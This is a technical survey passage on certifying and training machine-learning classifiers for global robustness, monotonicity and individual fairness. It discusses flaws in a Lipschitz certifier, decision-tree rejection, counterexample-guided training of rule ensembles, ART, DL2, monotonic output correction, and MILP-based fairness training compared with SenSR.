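A mistake in the program that computes the bounds Kᵢ and compares the scores can invalidate the guarantee. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had released.

The most damaging flaw affects layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers stay essentially the same. But the code computed Lipschitz constants that were far too low and reported a verified-robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified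 all 8,682.

The error arose in power iteration, which the code uses to compute spectral norms. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate of the norm is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. With tiny weights the true length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹, so each rescaling makes the vector too short and the estimate comes out too low.

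Another flaw occurs when several classes tie for the highest score. To find the strongest rival, the code excluded every class with the top score, when it should have excluded only the predicted class. If all classes tie, no rival is left and the rejection score becomes minus infinity. The code then certifies the input at every radius, even though the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. Rounding causes the remaining flaw. If a network has extremely small weights, its Lipschitz constants can round to zero, and the code then certifies everything.

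Even without these errors, power iteration is unsuitable for a certificate because it can underestimate the spectral norm. The norm is the largest possible value of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, and power iteration computes this ratio for a particular v, so its estimate can never be too high but can be too low. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Starting from (1, 1), successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1. An estimate that is too low makes the rejection score too low, and the network may then accept inputs that it should reject.

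Tobler and colleagues replace it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. The method replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root n times undoes the squaring. For the same example matrix, the estimates after zero, one and two rounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. The estimate is a valid upper bound after any number of rounds.

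The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny verified that whenever the code certifies an output, no input within the given distance can change the class. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms and covers fully connected ReLU networks without additive constants. The code uses exact fractions, and any rounding in its own calculations is accounted for.

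The verified certifier hardly changes the results for honestly trained networks. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the original code on the same network. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. So the flaws matter mainly when someone else supplies the weights or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for deployment in safety- or security-critical systems.

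The proof still assumes exact real arithmetic, but actual networks round after every operation. Murray showed that this gap can produce false certificates. In the ordinarily trained networks, the false certificates were for radii of about two millionths or less, and a search found none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but they magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. As a result, 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a nearby image that the network classified differently. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, the same was true of 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

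Murray's own certifier requires a larger lead, to allow for the greatest possible rounding error. This reduces verified-robust accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10, even after extra measurements that tighten the error bound. Murray's certifier also computes the norms of the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds, while the Dafny program took 19 hours. Murray checked the mathematical theory with a proof assistant, but did not verify the Python program that implements it. Users therefore have to choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the network and unverified code that accounts for it.

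### Rejection for decision trees

Lipschitz constants don't help with decision trees, whose output jumps at fixed thresholds, but those thresholds let one calculate directly where a small change can alter the class. Calzavara and colleagues identify a region in which the classifier is provably stable, meaning that no permitted change to an input alters its class. They keep the classifier's answer inside that region and output ⊥ everywhere else. The construction needs no retraining and works for any classifier for which one can find a stable region.

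They illustrate the analysis with a tree that has two features. If x₁ is at most 10, the class is + when x₂ is at most 5 and − otherwise. If x₁ is above 10, the class is + when x₂ is at most 8 and − otherwise. Suppose an attacker can change one feature by at most 1. The tree is then unstable in three places:

- x₁ ≤ 10 and 4 < x₂ ≤ 6, where a change in x₂ can cross the threshold at 5
- x₁ > 10 and 7 < x₂ ≤ 9, where a change in x₂ can cross the threshold at 8
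- 9 < x₁ ≤ 11 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 8, where a change in x₁ can cross the threshold at 10 and alter the class

The classifier with rejection accepts (12, 7) as +, since no single change of at most 1 moves it into a − region. It rejects (8, 6), because lowering x₂ to 5 would change the class from − to +. It accepts (10.5, 4) even though a change in x₁ can cross the threshold at 10, because the class is + on both sides. A check based only on distance to the nearest threshold would have rejected this input unnecessarily.

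If the classifier accepts an input, every input the attacker can reach from it gets the same class or ⊥, so accepted inputs cannot conflict. As with GloRo Nets, the midpoint argument allows a narrower rejection region when the permitted changes are symmetric. For pairs that differ by at most 1 in one feature, analysing changes of at most 0.5 is enough, which halves the width of the three bands.

Practical tree classifiers usually combine many trees by majority vote, and the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Calzavara and colleagues start from the unstable regions of the individual trees, since the vote can change only if at least one tree changes its output. They discard a region if they can prove that the vote is the same before and after any permitted change, and split it into smaller pieces if the answer is unclear. If the analysis reaches its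 step limit, it counts all undecided pieces as unstable. Stopping early therefore never produces a false acceptance, but it makes the classifier reject more inputs than necessary.

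## Training on counterexamples found by a verifier

A classifier with a rejection class avoids conflicting decisions by leaving some inputs undecided. If every input must receive an answer, one can instead search for violations and retrain until none are left. Computer scientists developed this procedure for generating programs automatically, under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It has four steps:

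1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Ask a verifier whether the classifier has the desired property, and stop if the verifier proves it.
3. Otherwise, turn the pair of inputs that the verifier returns into a constraint on the weights.
4. Retrain under all the constraints collected so far, and go back to step 2.

The loop makes good progress if each constraint rules out many violations besides the one the verifier found, and if retraining can satisfy the constraints exactly. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so Chen and colleagues built their method around a different kind of classifier.

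### An ensemble of rules

The classifier, which they call a logic ensemble, is a list of if-then rules. Their worked example concerns cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the rules is:

wasm < 0.5 and web workers < 1.5 → −1.99

The first feature is 1 if the site uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers, and 0 otherwise. If a site uses no WebAssembly and at most one web worker (a thread that runs in parallel), the rule adds −1.99 to its score. The classifier adds up the outputs of all rules whose conditions all hold and labels the site malicious if the total is at least zero. One can write any decision tree in this form, with one rule per leaf, but the rules need not form a tree. Training can change both the thresholds in the conditions and the rule outputs R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on.

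This structure makes exact verification possible because the score depends only on which conditions hold. For example, if the rules compare the number of web workers only with 1.5 and 4.5, changing that number from two to three or four does not change the score. The verifier therefore needs only one 0/1 variable for each condition and one for each rule. Linear constraints exclude impossible combinations, such as a site having both fewer than 1.5 and more than 4.5 web workers.

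The verifier covers pairs of inputs by using a second copy of all the variables for x′, as in a product network. Constraints make x and x′ agree on the features that the property holds fixed, and require their scores to violate the property. The result is a 0/1 integer program (a MILP whose variables can only be 0 or 1), and its solutions are the counterexamples.

### From a counterexample to a constraint

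In the cryptojacking example, the score must never fall when the number of web workers rises and the other feature stays the same. The verifier finds a violation. Two sites both use WebAssembly, one with 1 web worker and the other with 3, and the site with 3 gets the lower score. A single rule applies to each site. The first has output R₁ and the second R₂, so the violation disappears if

R₁ ≤ R₂

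This constraint also covers every other pair of sites to which the same two rules apply.

The trainer must then retrain the classifier with gradient descent, which cannot adjust thresholds directly because the score jumps at a threshold and is flat on either side. Chen and colleagues therefore train a smoothed copy of the rules, in which a steep S-shaped curve replaces each inequality and multiplication replaces each "and". After each update, the trainer moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints, a technique called projected gradient descent. If an update leads to R₁ = 1.2 and R₂ = 0.4, the nearest permitted values are 0.8 for both. After one pass through the training data, the trainer restores the sharp inequalities, keeps the new numbers, and runs the verifier again. In the example, the verifier now proves the property.

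A second example takes longer to repair. The property requires that the score change by at most 1 when the share of an account's tweets that contain links changes. The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score changes by 1.31 when this share drops from 0.9 to 0.223. After retraining on this counterexample, the classifier still violates the property for other accounts, so the loop continues.

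The full method alternates between two components, a booster and a fixer. The booster adds one decision tree to the classifier using XGBoost, a standard program for building tree ensembles. The fixer then runs the loop until the enlarged classifier has the property. Chen and colleagues repeat these two steps four to ten times.

### Which properties the method accepts

Finding the nearest permitted point is easy when the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The method therefore accepts any property that restricts the scores to a convex set. The requirement that two inputs receive the same class does not describe a convex set. With a threshold of zero, it permits the score pairs (4, 1) and (−2, −3), but not (1, −1), halfway between them.

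Chen and colleagues define five properties for security classifiers:

- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature, with all others unchanged, never lowers the score. For features such as the number of followers, the direction is reversed.
- Stability: changing a chosen feature to any other value moves the score by at most c.
- High confidence: changing low-cost features never overturns a "malicious" verdict with probability 0.98 or more.
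- Redundancy: low-cost features form groups, such as total tweets and tweets per day. A verdict with high confidence must survive any change that leaves at least one group untouched.
- Small neighbourhood: if no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most cε.

The high-confidence property is not convex either. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln 49 ≈ 3.89, so the property permits all score pairs in which the first score is below 3.89 or the second is at least zero. These pairs form an L-shaped region. The trainer uses a stronger condition, which requires the score to drop by less than 3.89. A score that starts at 3.89 or higher then remains above zero. This condition is linear, but it rules out some classifiers that have the original property.

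Several of these properties become fairness properties if sensitive attributes replace the low-cost features. Stability, for example, then limits how much a person's recorded sex can change the score. The experiments use only security data.

The strength of a certificate depends on its constants. For Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues set the stability limit to 8. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a change of 8 in the score can take an account from a 98% probability of being spam to 2%. A classifier can therefore meet this limit even if changing one feature that is cheap to manipulate reverses a high-confidence classification. Stricter limits reduce accuracy. When they lowered the limit from 8 to 2, the share of spam accounts detected fell from 86.0% to 83.3%, and the share of legitimate accounts wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

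### The price in accuracy

The experiments used datasets of 4,000 websites for cryptojacking, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 web addresses posted on Twitter. Chen and colleagues chose the properties partly on the basis of market research. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with names of at most four characters cost about $1,600 on average, compared with about $300 for longer names. The researchers therefore required that a longer name never lower an account's suspicion score, so that an attacker who wants to lower the score through the name has to buy a short one.

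The table shows the true positive rate (the share of malicious cases detected), followed by the false positive rate (the share of benign cases wrongly flagged).

| Property enforced | Cryptojacking | Twitter spam accounts | Twitter spam URLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100% / 0.3% | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 100% / 0.3% | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Stability | 100% / 0.3% | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
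| High confidence | 100% / 0.3% | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5% / 3.2% | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100% / 0.3% | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% |
| All of the above | 100% / 3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% | – |

On Twitter accounts, enforcing all five properties together lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points. On cryptojacking, enforcing four properties together left detection at 100% but raised the false positive rate about tenfold. That increase would matter in practice because most websites are harmless. If one site in a thousand mined cryptocurrency, the original classifier would raise about 3 false alarms for each real case, and the verified one about 32. For spam URLs, the largest dataset, the paper reports no classifier with all the properties.

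Deleting the low-cost features is a simpler way to get the high-confidence property, but on spam URLs this reduced detection to 79.9%, compared with 97.6% for the verified classifier that kept them. For monotonicity, XGBoost's built-in option outperformed the general method on both Twitter datasets. It detected 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false positives.

These results depend partly on restricting the features that early trees could use, as well as on the loop. To save time, Chen and colleagues built the first six of ten trees for the high-confidence property without any low-cost features, so those trees satisfied it automatically. For the Twitter classifier with five properties, only the last of six trees could use every feature. This schedule probably also affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues credit it for the classifier with all five properties ranking accounts better than the one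 with monotonicity alone.

### Does the loop always end?

Any classifier the algorithm returns has the property, because the loop stops only when the verifier has proved it. Mistakes in the smoothing or retraining cannot invalidate this guarantee, since the verifier checks the final rules. The guarantee depends on the integer program and its solver being correct.

Chen and colleagues also say that the algorithm always terminates, but they give no proof. The claim is not obvious, because retraining changes the thresholds as well as the rule outputs. After an update, different rules may apply to the site with 1 web worker. The same two sites can then violate monotonicity again, even though R₁ ≤ R₂ still holds.

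We can prove that the loop ends by counting combinations of rules. A constraint depends only on the combination of rules that apply to x and rules that apply to x′. The thresholds determine which combinations can occur, but they don't affect what the constraint requires of the rule outputs. Once the trainer enforces the constraint for a combination, no pair of inputs with that combination can violate the property, wherever the thresholds move. Every new counterexample must therefore involve a new combination. With k rules, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of rules for each input, so the loop can find at most 4ᵏ counterexamples per property. The proof assumes that the trainer keeps every earlier constraint and satisfies it exactly, and that the solver always has enough time to reach an answer.

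This limit is far too large to be useful in practice. Ten trees of depth 5 can have 320 rules, which allows more than 10¹⁹² combinations.

The algorithm returns "failure" if no rule outputs satisfy all the constraints. This cannot happen in exact arithmetic for the five properties above, because setting every rule output to zero satisfies them all, although the resulting classifier gives every input a score of zero and labels it malicious. The algorithm is therefore certain to produce a verified classifier for these properties eventually, but that classifier may not be useful. Failure is possible with properties that require particular scores. For example, one property might require a score of at least 1 for all sites with more than ten web workers, and another a score of at most −1 for all sites without WebAssembly. No classifier can satisfy both for a site with eleven web workers and no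 WebAssembly.

### Why the method does not carry over to neural networks

For a fixed input and fixed thresholds, a logic ensemble's score is a sum of rule outputs, so every constraint is linear in those outputs. A neural network multiplies weights from different layers, and its constraints are generally not convex. For example, if the network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) must satisfy f(1) ≤ f(2), the weights w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −3 are permitted because both outputs are 0, and w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 are permitted because the outputs are 3 and 6. The midpoint, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, violates the requirement because the outputs are −1 and −2. Finding the nearest permitted point is therefore not a routine calculation for a network with thousands of weights.

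The counting argument fails too. A network's score usually varies from one input to the next, so each of the infinitely many pairs of inputs produces its own constraint. Most weights also affect the scores of many inputs, so repairing one pair can create violations in others.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop of finding counterexamples and training on them must end for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU units. The proof assumes that the inputs form a box, the requirement is linear and the verifier always returns the worst violation. The loop ends because, for these models, a worst violation always lies at one of the box's finitely many corners.

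The proof needs the verifier to return the worst violation, because returning any violation can keep the loop running forever. Boetius and colleagues show this with the model θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. Starting from θ = 0, the trainer picks the smallest θ that satisfies the constraints so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the trainer reaches the correct answer, θ = 1, in one step. But if the verifier instead returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, the trainer raises θ just enough to remove each counterexample. θ then approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

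For neural networks with unbounded inputs, they construct a case in which the loop never ends, even with the worst violations. They could neither prove nor disprove termination for networks with bounded inputs, which is the usual case.

In practice, the loop often succeeds on small networks. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for handwritten digits and for ACAS Xu, a system of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Accepting any violation was usually faster than looking for the worst one, although it tended to take more rounds. For the digit networks, they saved more time by searching first with an attack, which follows the gradient towards a violation but cannot prove that none exists, and calling the verifier only when the attack found no more. Their requirements concern single inputs, whereas global robustness concerns pairs of inputs, which makes every call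 to the verifier harder.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, had less success with counterexamples. They used a verifier to find violations in eight ACAS Xu networks and added a penalty for those violations to the training loss. They saw no further improvement after 20 passes through the data, and most of the networks still violated their requirements. This may be partly because a penalty only discourages counterexamples, whereas each repair in the loop that Boetius and colleagues study must remove every counterexample found so far.

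*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, says it is still challenging to produce a network that is easy to verify by training on counterexamples alone. It recommends training on the verifier's output bounds, with counterexamples as an optional addition.

### Training on regions instead of points

ART, Lin and colleagues' method, is an early example of this approach. It divides the relevant part of the input space into regions and, for each region, computes a range guaranteed to contain each output. Its loss measures how badly the worst values in these ranges would violate the requirement. A loss of zero in every region proves that the requirement holds for all inputs.

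The ART paper illustrates this with a driving system that must report any object that is in front of the car and not moving away. Its "report" score must therefore exceed its "ignore" score over a range of speeds and angles. For the untrained network, the computed ranges are −4.25 to 6.25 for "report" and 0.125 to 7.625 for "ignore", so "ignore" could lead by as much as 11.875. Halving the region along each dimension reduces this bound to 9.125. The network is unchanged, so at least 2.75 of the original bound came from imprecise ranges. ART alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the worst regions. In this example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions.

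Lin and colleagues report that ART's loss reached zero for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, although Chen and colleagues write that it never did in ART's experiments. The retrained networks agreed with the original ones on about 96% of test inputs. The loss stayed above zero only on a second task, predicting vehicle collisions, where ART proved 481 of 500 requirements. An existing network for that task satisfied 328 but was more accurate, at 99.9% compared with 96.8% for ART.

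These results do not show that ART can enforce global robustness. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the requirements concern one input vector at a time. Global robustness concerns pairs of input vectors, which doubles the number of dimensions to ten. Halving every dimension once produces 1,024 regions instead of 32, and each further round of halving multiplies the number of regions by another 1,024.

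### Training on attacks

Attacks are much cheaper than verifiers, so many methods use them alone. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, made this approach available for a wide range of properties by translating logical formulas into losses. The main rules are:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "φ and ψ" becomes the sum of the two losses
- "φ or ψ" becomes their product

The loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. For example, the high-confidence property requires that the probability for x be at most 0.98 or the score of x′ be at least zero. If the probability is 0.99 and the score is −1, the loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Training can reduce the loss by raising the score of x′ or by lowering the classifier's confidence in x. Lowering confidence brings the classifier closer to satisfying the property vacuously, with no input's probability above 0.98.

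For each batch of training examples, DL2 runs an attack to find inputs that violate the formula, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at those inputs. Fischer and colleagues call some of their constraints global, but these cover only the neighbourhoods of data points. For example, their "global robustness" requires the classifier to give the correct class a high probability everywhere within ε of a training example, which is a form of local robustness.

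Within those neighbourhoods, DL2 raised the share of CIFAR-10 test cases that satisfied this robustness constraint from 0% to 99.95%, with no loss of accuracy. Other constraints were harder. One requires the outputs on the line between two images to change gradually from one image's outputs to the other's, and only 42% of test cases on handwritten digits satisfied it after training. A limit on how fast the scores can change reduced accuracy on pictures of clothing from 93% to 81%. These percentages depend on the attack, which may overlook violations.

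Chen and colleagues tested whether such training also makes properties hold everywhere. They trained 13 networks with DL2, each for one property on one of their datasets, then attacked them across the whole input space and found violations of the intended property in 11. Whether the other two satisfy their properties is unknown, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no violation exists. The networks were otherwise good classifiers. On spam URLs, they detected about 99% of the malicious cases, more than the verified logic ensembles did.

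*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) removes DL2's restriction to the neighbourhoods of data points. Its attack can search any box in the input space, including one that covers the whole space, and users can choose between DL2's translation and several others. The box must have fixed limits for each input, so it cannot directly express that x and x′ are close, because the limits on x′ would depend on x. Using x and the difference d = x′ − x as inputs would avoid this problem. Requiring every feature of d to lie between −ε and ε defines a box, and a product network can compute f(x) and f(x + d) side by side. The search would then range over all close pairs, but it would still be an attack, so the trained network would still need a verifier.

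### Correcting the predictions

If retraining cannot remove every violation, one can correct the network's answers when it is used. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) combine both approaches for monotonicity in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. The violations they address are common. In a network that predicts heart disease, almost 99% of test patients had a counterexample for at least one of the two features whose increase should never lower the predicted risk.

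The retraining method uses an exact solver to find the worst violations relative to each training example, then adds these inputs to the training data. The new inputs have no true labels, so in classification tasks they receive the label of the original example. On average, retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62%. The number fell from 84 to 0 for working hours on the Adult income dataset, but only from about 60 to 40 for the two heart disease features together. Even a count of zero does not prove that the model has no violations, because the solver searched only for those involving the test examples.

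The proof comes from the correction. Suppose a network values a house with two rooms more highly than an otherwise identical house with three. Sivaraman and colleagues then give the larger house the smaller one's price. In general, they replace the network's output with

f̂(x) = the highest f(x′) over all x′ ≤ x

where x′ ≤ x means that x′ is no larger than x in the monotonic features and equal to it in all others. Increasing a monotonic feature of x only adds candidates for x′, so the maximum cannot fall. The corrected output is therefore monotonic whatever the weights are.

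Each prediction now requires a call to the solver, but one of the two inputs is already known. For a small network that predicts fuel consumption, a call took a few seconds, while finding the worst violation among all pairs took 48 minutes. The correction hardly changed the prediction error. Combined with retraining, it reduced the mean squared error for Boston house prices from 14.4 to as little as 11.1.

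The same correction does not produce global robustness. It works for monotonicity because ≤ is transitive. If x″ ≤ x′ and x′ ≤ x, then x″ ≤ x, so every candidate for x′ is also a candidate for x. Closeness is not transitive, and taking the maximum over all points reachable by a sequence of small steps would again force a constant output on a connected space.

The correction does work for the fairness property that compares only people with identical non-sensitive features. Replacing each person's score with the highest score over all values of the sensitive attributes gives the same score to people who differ only in those attributes. With two recorded sexes and five racial categories, this takes ten evaluations of the network and doesn't require a solver.

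## Using a MILP solver inside the fairness loss

Taking the highest score over all values of the sensitive attributes makes a network fair only if similar people are defined as those who match exactly on everything else. Many metrics also count people with slightly different incomes or qualifications as similar. Benussi and colleagues handle such metrics by training the network so that its score changes little between similar people. They use a MILP solver to find the largest change around each training example and add that change to the loss.

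### A single training step

For a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, the loss is

λ · L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (1 − λ) · |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|

Here xᵢ* is the input within distance ε of xᵢ whose score differs most from f(xᵢ). The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalises unfairness, and λ sets the balance between them. Benussi and colleagues keep λ at 1 for the first half of training, so that the network first learns the task, and then lower it to 0.5.

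For each batch of examples, the program writes the current network and the metric as a MILP with two inputs, as in a product network. It fixes one input at xᵢ and lets the solver choose the other. It then runs the network on the inputs the solver chose, computes the loss and updates the weights by gradient descent. It discards the MILP after each batch, so a later update can undo an earlier improvement. The trainer for logic ensembles, by contrast, keeps every constraint it has collected.

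Consider a network with a single unit, whose score is

f(x, s) = ReLU(x + 0.5s − 0.6)

Here x is a qualification between 0 and 1, and s is a sensitive attribute that is either 0 or 1. Two people are similar if their values of x differ by at most 0.1, whatever their values of s. The training example (x, s) = (0.5, 0) has a score of ReLU(−0.1) = 0. Among the people similar to it, (0.6, 1) has the highest score, 0.5, so the penalised difference is 0.5.

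The unit is active at (0.6, 1), so the derivative of the difference is 0.6 with respect to the weight on x, and 1 with respect to both the weight on s and the constant. The unit is inactive at the training example, which therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. With λ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring the prediction loss, one update changes the weight on x from 1 to 0.97, the weight on s from 0.5 to 0.45, and the constant from −0.6 to −0.65. The worst difference at this training example falls from 0.5 to 0.382.

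### Encoding the network and the metric

A MILP can contain linear constraints and whole-number variables, but no curves. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the functions applied to them need to be put in linear form. Benussi and colleagues describe each function by its values at a series of grid points. In the example, the input z of the ReLU lies between −0.6 and 0.9. At the grid points −0.6, 0 and 0.9, the ReLU has the values 0, 0 and 0.9. In the MILP, z is a weighted average of the grid points, and the output is the average of the function's values at those points, with the same weights. For z = 0.5, the weights are 4/9 on 0 and 5/9 on 0.9, so the output is 0.5, which is the ReLU's exact value.

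Without a further rule, the solver could also reach z = 0.5 by taking a weighted average of −0.6 and 0.9, which would give 0.66, a value the unit never outputs for that z. A 0/1 variable for each segment prevents this by forcing the solver to choose one segment and put weight only on its two ends. These variables also make the problem hard. A layer of 64 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of segments, so the solver must exclude nearly all of them without checking each one.

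The encoding is exact for ReLU because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns the last sum into a probability, is curved, so the MILP allows a narrow range of values at each z. Between z = 0 and z = 1 the sigmoid bends downwards, so the straight line joining its ends lies below it and the tangent at the middle lies above it. At z = 0.5, these lines allow values from 0.6155 to the true value, 0.6225. Splitting the curve into more segments narrows the range. With 32 equal segments between −5 and 5, the joining lines are never more than about 0.0012 from the curve. Benussi and colleagues use 32 grid points but space them unevenly, which they found more accurate when there are few points.

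Similarity must also be expressed as linear constraints. If the metric is the largest weighted difference across features, each feature with a positive weight has its own limit on how much it can differ. Sensitive attributes have weight zero, so the solver can change them freely. Each categorical feature becomes a group of 0/1 variables that must add up to one. If the metric uses a neural network to compare people, the MILP includes that network as well.

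The Mahalanobis metric is harder to encode because its formula contains squares. Benussi and colleagues rotate the coordinates until the matrix S has entries only on its diagonal, then limit the difference along each rotated axis separately. With two axes of weight 1, the similar people form a disc of radius ε, and the constraints describe the square around it, whose corners are 1.41ε from the centre. With 36 such axes, the corners are 6ε away. The solver may therefore treat some dissimilar people as similar. The certificate remains valid because it still covers every similar pair, but it can overstate the unfairness.

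Benussi and colleagues learn S from data. They fit a model that predicts the sensitive attribute (sex or race) from the other features, and use its weights to find the directions that predict it. The metric ignores differences along these directions and measures ordinary distance across the rest.

### Taking the gradient at the solver's answer

The worst input xᵢ* depends on the weights, but the gradient step treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(w) be the maximum of g(w, x) over all permitted x. If exactly one x attains the maximum and g is smooth in w, the gradient of φ is the gradient of g with respect to w at that x. Changing the weights slightly may move the worst input, but that movement has no first-order effect on the maximum. The theorem also applies to categorical inputs, because the permitted inputs need not form a continuum.

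*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the theorem to justify training on the worst perturbed version of each input. It also makes the stronger claim that the gradient at any worst input, if nonzero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

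When worst cases tie, a gradient step that improves one can make another worse. Suppose two similar people differ from the training example by u + 2v and u − 2v, where u and v are weights, and currently u = 1 and v = 0. Both differences are 1. If the solver returns the first person, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it changes the weights to 0.9 and −0.2. The first difference falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. Lowering u alone would have reduced both. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such a direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method approximates the best direction using a finite set of worst cases. Latorre and colleagues found it more stable than standard adversarial training, but the standard method still performed better for one common type of ReLU network, and they had no theory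 that explained why.

Smoothness can fail too, because the highest point of a piecewise linear function often lies exactly where two pieces meet. The score x − 2 · ReLU(x − w) rises until x = w and then falls. Its maximum is w, so the derivative of the maximum with respect to w is 1. But differentiating the score with respect to w at the fixed point x = w gives 0 if the ReLU is treated as inactive there and 2 if it is treated as active, instead of the correct value of 1.

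An exact solver does avoid one source of error. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can mislead if the search stops at an input far from the worst one, which often happens in practice because people limit the number of steps. A solver that runs out of time can have the same problem.

### Fixing one input or neither

The training problem fixes one person at a training example and lets the other vary. The certification problem lets both vary over the whole input space, and its answer is δ_max, the largest difference over all similar pairs.

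In the one-unit network, the training example (0.5, 0) has a worst difference of 0.5. The worst difference over all pairs is 0.6, for instance between (0.6, 0), who scores 0, and (0.7, 1), who scores 0.6. If the training data contains nobody near these two, training never penalises the difference between them. The gradient step above, for example, reduced the worst difference at the training example by 0.118, but reduced the worst difference over all pairs by only 0.053, from 0.6 to 0.547.

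A guarantee requires an upper bound on δ_max. The training problem searches only some of the pairs, so even if it is solved exactly for every training point, the largest result is a lower bound. Certification covers every pair, and the solver maintains an upper bound as it runs, so Benussi and colleagues can stop it after 180 seconds and still have a valid certificate, though perhaps a loose one. Certification also examines the finished network, whereas the results from training apply to weights that the next update replaces.

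Zhang and Sun (2025) observe in *Correct-By-Construction* that certified training often guarantees fairness only around given inputs. Benussi and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method that certifies only a finite set of people, since the classifier could still be unfair to others. Their own certificates avoid this limitation, but their training step shares it.

Freeing both inputs also makes the problem harder to solve. The MILP needs variables for both copies of the network, whereas fixing xᵢ turns one copy into constants. It also has to account for the final sigmoid, because the difference between two probabilities depends on where the sums lie on the curve. Sums of 0 and 1 give probabilities 0.23 apart, but sums of 4 and 5 give probabilities only 0.01 apart. When xᵢ is fixed, the person with the highest or the lowest sum always has the most different probability, and a solver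 could find both without encoding the final sigmoid.

### SenSR, the gradient-based alternative

Benussi and colleagues compare their method with SenSR, which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) introduced in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. It imitates a type of investigation in which researchers change the names on job applications and check whether employers respond differently. For each training example, SenSR looks for the input x that maximises

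L(yᵢ, f(x)) − μ · d(x, xᵢ)²

and then updates the weights to reduce the prediction loss at that input. The penalty μ discourages the search from moving to people who are not comparable. SenSR adjusts μ during training, raising it when the average squared distance exceeds a budget ε and lowering it when the average is below the budget.

The search follows the gradient, so it can miss the worst input. In the one-unit network, the score is flat around (0.5, 0) because the unit is inactive there. A search that starts at this point doesn't move and finds no difference, while the MILP solver finds (0.6, 1) immediately. Larger networks have fewer completely flat regions, and a random starting point can help, but neither guarantees that the search finds the maximum.

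SenSR also differs from Benussi and colleagues' loss in what it penalises. Suppose a man who repaid his loan has a score of 0.6, and an otherwise identical woman would score 0.99. Benussi and colleagues' loss penalises the difference of 0.39. SenSR adds no penalty for it at this example, because the woman's score is closer to the correct label. It would add one if the data also contained the woman, with the same label, because the search starting from her would find the man, whose score is further from that label.

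SenSR's budget limits the average squared distance, so SenSR can move some people far as long as it moves others little. At ε = 0.2, the MILP keeps each person within 0.2, apart from the looseness of the box, whereas SenSR allows an average squared distance of 0.2, or a typical distance of about 0.45.

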